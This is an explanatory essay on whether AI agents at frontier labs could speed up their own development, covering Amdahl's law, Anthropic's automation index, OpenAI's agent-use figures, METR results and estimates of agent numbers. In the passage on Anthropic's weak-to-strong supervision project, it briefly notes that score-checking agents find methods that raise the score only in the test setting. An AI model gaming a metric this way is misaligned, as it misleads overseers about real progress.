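# What Limits AI Self-Improvement at Frontier Labs: Compute, Data or Organisation?

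## What would it take for AI to speed up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became practical in the 2020s, when the companies that train the most capable models (the frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) began handing parts of their own research to AI agents. An agent is a running instance of an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Agents now write most of the code at the leading labs and run many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the goals. Researchers disagree about what would happen if the labs handed over the rest of their research. Progress might keep accelerating, or a shortage of chips, data or human attention might keep it closer to its present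 pace.

### How a lab builds a model

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the neural network's structure or a new way to filter the text it learns from. Researchers code each idea and test it on small models, where most fail. The lab combines the ideas that work in one large training run. For a leading model, this run takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The lab then trains the model further to make it an assistant or an agent, evaluates its abilities and safety, and releases it, often after the lab's own researchers have been using it for a while.

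In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide the work of AI development between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Their paper reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from the labs, government and academia. They acknowledge that nobody has a detailed and widely accepted picture of what the work consists of. This matters because every forecast of automation depends on a guess about how much of the work agents can take over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws much the same line between engineering and research, and identifies the remaining human advantage as judgement about which problems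 matter and which results to trust.

AI development depends on five inputs. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or agents. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to test ideas. Training compute is used to train the final model, and inference compute runs trained models, including the lab's own research agents. The fifth input is data: text, code, records of human work, and practice tasks on which a model can learn by trial and error. Much of the same hardware can serve all three compute uses, so a chip running an agent is unavailable for the experiments that agent proposes.

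*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research as needing two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. Automation multiplies cognitive labour but does not directly increase compute, so it matters a great deal how far labour can substitute for compute.

A lab can improve its models by using more compute and data, or by finding better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software broadly, as everything except the hardware: network designs, training algorithms, ways of obtaining good data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools. Effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, puts both kinds of improvement on one scale. The paper cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch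 AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab that bought no chips for two years could train as though it had eight times as many. The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval for the doubling time is five to fourteen months, so the two-year gain could be anything from about three times to nearly thirty.

### From Good's argument to the present terms

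The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI could speed up its own development in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

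Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They support the claim that each machine could build a better one, but give no reason to think that the second redesign would take less time than the first. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines could keep getting better while progress slows indefinitely. An explosion also requires improvements to speed up research faster than further improvements become harder to find. Good also assumed a machine that beats people at everything, whereas the labs have started with agents that are far better than people at some research tasks and worse at others.

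The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, points to a 2008 blog post that described recursion as giving an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. That description suggests a single program editing itself. Salvaggio asks what the "self" refers to, which is a fair question because what improves at a lab today is a succession of separately trained models, along with the code, data and staff around them.

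The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, starts with AI research automation (the institute writes "AI R&D automation"), which is the handing over of AI research and engineering work from people to AI systems. This is already happening, and it makes a feedback loop possible, because a stronger model can do more of the research, which may then produce an even stronger model. The institute uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this loop, with no human intervention. Anthropic uses the term similarly, to mean a system that could design and develop its own successor autonomously.

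Full automation, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are often confused because one phrase is used for all three. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all of a lab's research and engineering without human work. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, is a process that can run with people still involved. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last, for at least several rounds. A lab could reach full automation, speed up sharply once, and then find that every new generation took as long as the one before. According to the institute's primer, there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as to speed up.

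### Better software, or more chips as well

I. J. Good wrote about machines designing machines. In practice, this feedback loop can pass through several industries, and Forethought distinguishes three versions by what the AI systems improve.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a new model and less for adjustments to an existing one. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines for the factories. The factories then have to adopt the new technology and produce a new stock of chips, which takes many months. The chip production loop also needs robots to mine the materials and to build and run the plants, and a new plant takes years.

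A software-only explosion would run on the first loop alone, with better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought expects that loop to close first because the work is entirely virtual and labs can generate the data for automating it from their own daily operations, whereas much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at other companies. The fixed stock is a simplification, as Forethought says, since labs will keep buying hardware, but it isolates the question of whether better software alone could cause an explosion. If it could, the time it takes to build factories would not prevent a sudden change. Otherwise, an explosion might still come through the chip industry, but later, more gradually, and with many more companies and countries involved.

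### Amdahl's law

The most common reason for doubting large speed-ups comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, considered machines that split a calculation among many processors. Some part of a calculation usually has to run in sequence, and extra processors don't speed up that part, so it limits how much faster the whole calculation can run. The same limit applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster.

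Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share p of it becomes s times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, goes on as before. The job now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so that

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose agents do 90% of a lab's research work ten times faster and people do the remaining 10% at the old pace. Then p = 0.9 and s = 10, so the work takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, which is a 5.3-fold speedup. The human part now takes more than half of the total time. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the work would still take 0.1 of the original time, so the overall speedup can't exceed tenfold, however large s is.

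| Share of work accelerated (p) | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | No limit on agents' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI agents are fast, making them faster does little to speed up AI development, but widening the range of what they can do helps a great deal. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a new bottleneck as the company's model Claude produced more code. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however much the other steps improve. Staff also had far more ideas and prototypes than they could pursue.

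Amdahl's law most strongly challenges forecasts of very large speed-ups. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, assumed that AI would multiply the pace of AI research by 5 once it matched the best human coders, by 25 once it matched the best researchers, and eventually by 2,000. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that multipliers this large require nearly every part of the work to accelerate, including data cleaning, safety evaluations and activities that do not exist yet. Under the law, a 25-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 4% of the work stays at human pace. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05%, or a little over a minute in a forty-hour week.

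The forecasters had a good but limited answer. Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a better researcher can get the same results with fewer. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. Under the formula, research could then become at most twice as fast. But if AI chose experiments so well that only a third as many were needed, running them would take a sixth of the original total time, and research could become up to six times as fast. The essay replies that research is not a simple product of two factors, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will likely acquire well after it can run them.

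In the discussion beneath the essay, its author conceded a different point, that the objection had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. *AI 2027*'s "superhuman AI researcher" would probably have to be competitive with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision, which puts p close to one by definition. The law then allows the large multipliers, but all the difficulty of the last few hard-to-automate tasks moves into the time it takes to reach the milestone, which the law doesn't predict.

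So the share p is better thought of as changing over time. Toner and colleagues describe several courses it could take. Agents might take over an ever larger share, with each gain in speed helping to automate the remaining work until they do all of it. They might take over the work but capabilities could still level off, because the research no longer yields enough to drive the next round of improvement. The share might stop rising, with agents writing all the code while people continue to devise the research programmes. Or progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research could move very fast with humans still central to it.

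Those who expect better agents to compound quickly think next year's agents will be able to overcome today's obstacles. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that anyone who believes a lab with fewer researchers and less time, but the same total compute, would make much less progress should also believe that a large number of very fast automated researchers would make much more. Others expect chips, data or people to set the pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds an organisational limit, since extra agents help only to the extent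 that a lab can divide up their work and combine the results. Observation may not settle the disagreement quickly. Toner and colleagues found at a 2025 workshop that the trouble models then had with a mouse and keyboard could be interpreted as a sign of limited general intelligence or as a fault in the software tools around them, depending on what the observer already expected.

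## How much AI research do agents already do?

Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on the share of a lab's work that AI speeds up, and by the summer of 2026 that share was no longer small. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, its people had worked more hours than its agents. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports six agent-hours per employee-hour for August, but it counts only interactive agents and compares them with all employees, so the two ratios can't be used to rank the labs.

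Frontier labs already do research with a mix of people and agents, so today's pace of progress includes whatever the agents contribute. A forecaster who compares a fully automated lab with one staffed only by people will count gains that labs have already made as gains from full automation.

The number of hours agents work is a poor measure of the size of those gains. An agent can spend an afternoon on an approach that a person would have dropped in ten minutes, though it can also finish some tasks much faster than a person would. Counting hours also doesn't distinguish an agent that runs a whole project from one that tidies up someone else's code.

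### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of the work Claude was leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things the company thinks the public should be able to follow: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents, and how a lab divides its compute. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index measures the first.

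The index uses a 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers had divided a frontier lab's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and used the scale to rate how far they thought current AI automated each task. At level 0, AI takes no part. The scale then rises through assistance and collaboration to level 4, where AI leads, doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. At level 5, AI works without human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, likens the levels to those for self-driving cars.

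Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 nested categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned each one an automation level.

On this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was at level 5.

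Steady improvement can produce a jump as sudden as the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because the measure has a threshold. If many tasks are just below level 4, a slightly better model can bring many of them up to it at once. In August, roughly two-thirds of the work was between collaboration and AI leadership, so another jump is possible for the same reason. But the easiest tasks may have reached level 4 first, in which case the rest will take longer.

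The index can't be converted into a speed-up either. If the 26% were a share of working time, which it may not be, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went on at the old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true figure could be much higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, if supervising Claude used up much of the time saved.

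Using Claude as the rater is an obvious weakness. A separate model makes the final judgement, so no instance marks its own report, but two versions of Claude may make the same mistakes, such as taking a confidently written work log as proof that the work was good. Sampling from written records probably also misses some of what people do, such as a corridor conversation that ends a project. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics of this kind. If they rated even a few hundred of the same tasks by hand, they could show how far Claude's ratings are off and in which direction.

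The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more basic doubt, because level 5 seems to him to describe autonomy on individual tasks, which is much less than an AI system that builds its own successor. He expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the essential work between tasks that is hard to write down. If he is right, Anthropic could report 100% at level 5 and still be some way from full automation, because it would depend on its staff for work that nobody has defined as a task.

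### More code, and how much it is worth

Data on code go back further than the index. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code, not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

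Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll, its research staff put their own gain in output at about fourfold. Making code easier to produce also changes which jobs are worth doing. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives the project as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so counting it as four years of saved labour would include time the company would never have spent.

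Narayanan points to the wider software industry as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but he thinks they release software only moderately faster and that the benefit to users remains unclear. Unlike a software company, a research lab writes much of its code to run experiments, and that code is no longer needed once the results come in. Long-term maintenance, one of Narayanan's concerns, matters less for such code, though it still matters a great deal for the infrastructure on which every experiment runs.

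The outcomes of engineers' requests are better evidence that agents are replacing some human work. Anthropic sorts its Claude Code sessions by difficulty and counts a session as a success if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

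A Claude model judged these sessions too, and engineers may have changed what they asked for over the six months. OpenAI's figures, which come from its own automated classifier, also show success rates generally rising between January and July. However, OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a researcher had to step in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs steering once in a day's work still saves most of the day, but it can't run a project unsupervised.

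Some evidence of the change at OpenAI doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

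### Experiments with a fixed goal

Agents do best when people have already decided what counts as success. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

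That comparison doesn't show how much faster the researcher could make the code in a week, though few people would expect a 52-fold speedup. More importantly, the gain is measured against the test's starting code. Engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from a lab's main training code already, because each run costs so much, so no model could make that code 52 times faster by the same means. The test is better evidence of how well models can repeatedly change, run and time code, which fills much of a research engineer's day, than of how much faster a lab could train its next model.

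Anthropic gave its agents much more freedom in a project on AI safety that it published in April 2026. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which researchers study as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's result is the fraction of the gap that it recovers:

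gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with one another. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour.

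Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 to 100 hours, so the agents had eight to ten times as long. The comparison is uneven, but the result is still relevant because a lab with enough chips can get more hours of work by running agents in parallel. A more serious problem is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that can check their score after every attempt will find whatever raises it, including methods that work only in the test setting, and someone then has to notice that those methods don't work elsewhere. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for this project, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human contribution.

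### Deciding what to try next

To measure judgement more directly, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice had sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favoured the model 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

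Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. Even with this selection, the model failed to improve on the researcher's misstep in about a third of cases. A good researcher makes many sound decisions for each poor one, and a lab that replaced them all with the model's choices could easily end up worse off. Anthropic itself uses the researcher's choice as a baseline for comparing models over time, but the sample is small even for that purpose. With 129 moments, chance alone gives each percentage a margin of about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

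METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested judgement with tasks from outside the labs. It is best known for measuring "time horizons". It times people on a large set of tasks and works out how long a task can get before a model usually fails. On software tasks, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

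METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results for public models on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

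The failure at designing evaluations matters more here than the one in philosophy, because evaluations help labs decide which ideas work. The result may understate what agents inside labs can do, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living and may set a high bar, and labs often use new models internally before releasing them. Still, the model did far better than a person would in a day on the speed-up test, where people supplied the measure of success, but produced nothing the experts wanted when it had to devise the measure itself.

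The way models are trained may explain this pattern. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from a score on each. This works well when a program can check the answer within seconds. A new research direction may take months to prove good or bad, and by then it is hard to say which decision was responsible, so a model learns far less from it.

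Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work points to a smaller but similar gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In an earlier trial in February, AI had failed every task that one senior researcher gave it. Epoch AI studies the AI industry and doesn't train frontier models, so its work is only partly like a lab's. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the jobs, because a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs someone who can identify what is missing.

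### The work that people keep

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic gives much the same account of what people still do better, but adds recognising when an approach is a dead end.

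OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six categories of research work, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring runs also increased notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. OpenAI measured use in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, which exaggerates the imbalance because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may take a million tokens. But planning's small share fits with what OpenAI says about who makes the decisions.

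Whether the remaining human work slows down the rest depends on how often research requires it, and Anthropic argues that this is rare. It says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On this view, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before, and progress still compounds. Anthropic also thinks that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

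The second point may well be right, and the rise from 51% to 64% is weak evidence for it. The first is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of its next-step test, which describes day-to-day research as largely a series of decisions about what to do next. If so, nearly every experiment requires judgement, as does the rare big idea. Someone has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and whether to adjust or abandon a method after a third failed run. Agents, like researchers, can recover from a bad decision, but only if they notice it. An agent that doesn't will keep using chips that another experiment could have used.

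## How many agents would a lab have before and after full automation?

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion begin with a sudden increase in research labour. In a paper on a software intelligence explosion, published by Forethought in March 2025, Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and they expect much faster progress as a result. They are comparing agents with people. But a lab close to full automation would already be running a great many agents, so the size of the change depends on how many more it could add and how much better they would be.

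### The agents already at work

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to a Chinese news report on the company's figures (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*). If 30,000 was the average around the clock, the agents worked about 5 million hours a week, equivalent to 126,000 people working 40 hours each. If it was a daytime peak, the total was much lower.

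Wilmers and colleagues found that agents worked six hours that month for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that an employee directs. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of their study. If agents that run on their own are included, agents first worked more hours than the staff in March 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary. The ratio for all agents therefore rose from about one to more than six in five months, at a company that had tripled in size within a year.

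Some of those hours may be waiting time. The Korean summary puts waiting for human input at about 80% of the time in interactive sessions. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as a share of the delays in sessions, which is a much weaker claim. If the Korean version is right and the agent-hours include waiting, six agent-hours contain only 1.2 hours of work, and 19 contain 3.8. Full automation would remove that waiting, and the same 30,000 sessions could do up to five times as much work. They would need more chips, because an agent waiting for a reply uses almost no computing power.

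Any figure for the number of agents before full automation also goes out of date quickly. Emberson finds that agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, is doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users were running up as much as $23,000 a day. If the number of agents at Anthropic had doubled every month from August, it would have reached 240,000 in November.

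### How many agents the chips could run

The number of agents a lab could run after full automation depends on its chips:

agents = (tokens per second × share given to research) / (tokens per second per agent)

Labs rarely publish how many tokens they produce, so Epoch AI estimated the number for OpenAI in 2025, using two methods.

The first method starts from the hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) for running models, or 44% of its total compute. Chips reach only a fraction of their top speed when they run a language model, and Epoch AI assumed a range of 5% to 30%. That left around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter (a number learned in training) that it uses. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes 100 to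 600 billion operations. The result is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second method starts from customer usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and outside developers' use of the model might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of about 19 trillion. Google's models were reportedly handling about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the estimate is at least plausible.

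Epoch AI then converted tokens into "digital workers" in two ways. One digital worker equals one person's eight-hour day on tasks that the models can already do. The first conversion assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in a working day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. The second uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day's worth of such tasks. Dividing 19 trillion by those numbers gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

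The METR conversion is the better guide for research because it is based on how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. The conversion from thinking speed assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. But METR's tasks are all in software, and the number of tokens needed to match an hour of human work varies with the kind of work. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Epoch AI's combined estimate was about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which divides a lab's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

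A digital worker is a quantity of work, so the 7 million can't be compared directly with 30,000 running agents, but the token count can. OpenAI's output in 2025 was 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million a second. If an agent produces 100 tokens a second without a break, that is enough for 2.2 million agents. A tenth of that output would support 220,000 research agents, about seven times as many agents as Anthropic was running in August 2026.

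| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion | 19 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 116 million | 220 million | 1.16 billion |
| Share given to research agents | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Tokens per second per agent | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Agents running at once | 29,000 | 220,000 | 11.6 million |
| Multiple of 30,000 | 1 | 7 | 390 |

The low and high cases use the two ends of Epoch AI's hardware estimate, and the shares and speeds are assumptions. Each case also sets every input either against or in favour of a large increase, so both are less likely than the middle case. Still, the range is so wide that we can't conclude much from the arithmetic alone. The share given to research matters as much as any other input in the table, and it is a business decision. A lab that believed its agents could do everything its researchers do might well take chips away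 from customers and give up the revenue to run more agents.

The training run gives a separate check on the number of agents, because the chips that train a model can run it afterwards. GPT-4's training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over about 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At about 10¹² operations per token, the same hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 30,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. This is probably too high, because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one. If a lab makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data, training takes a hundred times as much compute, but producing each token takes only ten times as much. The lab can therefore run ten times as many copies, or 300,000. This is why forecasters have expected the number of agents to keep growing even as models get bigger. The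 argument fails if models also use many more tokens on each problem, as they have since they learned to reason at length before answering.

### One company's figures

The middle case combines OpenAI's chips in 2025 with Anthropic's agents in 2026. OpenAI's figures for mid-August 2026 allow a rough comparison within one company, although the estimate of its total capacity is still from 2025.

The top 10% of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 of inference a day, and the next 40% each used at least $600. Even if the other half used nothing, the average was at least $940. If the research organisation has 2,000 people, its agents were using at least $1.9 million of inference a day. GPT-5's output cost customers $10 per million tokens, so OpenAI's daily capacity of 19 trillion tokens would sell for $190 million, and a tenth of it for $19 million. On these numbers, a tenth of OpenAI's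 capacity was at most about ten times what its research agents were already using.

With 4,000 people, the multiple would be at most five. It would be higher if OpenAI has added a lot of capacity since the 2025 estimate, which is likely, as its compute spending rose from $6 billion to $13 billion in the year to mid-2025. Growth in agent use would lower it. If use kept doubling every month after mid-August, research agents would have been using the whole tenth by early December.

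OpenAI's figures also suggest that 100 tokens a second is too little for a working research agent. At GPT-5's price, a stream of that speed costs $3.60 an hour. For each day an OpenAI researcher worked, agents worked 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours, so the agents cost at least $38 an hour. The Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models cost Anthropic about $22.50 an hour. These costs may be higher than $3.60 partly because newer models cost more per token and partly because agents reread long files at every step, which adds to the bill. Customer prices are only a rough guide to the chips involved. But if a real agent needs six to ten times the computing power of a plain stream, the number of agents the lab could run after full automation in the middle case falls from 220,000 to roughly 20,000 to 35,000, about as many as Anthropic runs now.

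### Agents compared with people

Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Seven million digital workers would be a 700-fold increase over that staff. OpenAI's whole token output would support 73 times as many agents as the 30,000 Anthropic already runs, and a tenth of that output would support seven times as many. Counting today's agents makes the increase about ten times smaller, and leaving nine-tenths of the chips to other uses makes it about ten times smaller again.

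Eth and Davidson's assumption about numbers still holds, since even 30,000 agents far outnumber the leading human researchers. Their inference from those numbers to much faster progress is less secure. When they wrote, in March 2025, agents did little of the work at any lab, so comparing agents with people was close to comparing them with the actual workforce. By August 2026 much of the increase in agents had already happened, so a forecast that applies the full 700-fold increase to the 2026 rate of progress counts that part twice.

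A good reply is that the number of agents would grow after the first day. The price of a given level of language model performance has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. Some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so Forethought estimates that software improvements alone would halve the price about every six months. At that rate, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could run four times as many agents of the same ability after a year, and more if the agents themselves found the savings faster. Labs have tended to use part of each gain to build a more capable model, which means fewer additional agents but better ones.

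Agents could also be scarce at first. Models solve harder problems when they use more tokens, so the first AI that can match top experts may be very expensive to run. If a human expert costs $300 an hour and the AI costs ten times as much for the same hour's work, a lab with $15 million of compute an hour, or about $130 billion a year, could run 5,000 agents at once. They would work all week, about four times as many hours as a person, and so do the work of 20,000 experts. That would leave no compute for customers or experiments.

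Twenty thousand top experts would still be an extraordinary research staff, but that is a small fraction of the 7 million in Epoch AI's estimate. How long the shortage lasted would depend on how quickly running costs fell. After a year, the lab would have the equivalent of 80,000 experts if costs halved every six months, or about 200,000 if they halved every 3.6 months. In the meantime, it could also run a much larger number of weaker, cheaper agents, and would have to decide which problems to assign to the expensive ones.

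### Ability, speed and shared mistakes

An hour of an agent's work in 2026 is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. According to Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's latest figures, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They finished 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

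The effect on the calculation can be large. Let q be the value of an average agent-hour as a fraction of a researcher's hour. With 19 agent-hours to each employee-hour, as in Anthropic's research organisation, the lab's labour uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies the useful research labour of its staff) is

labour uplift = 1 + 19q

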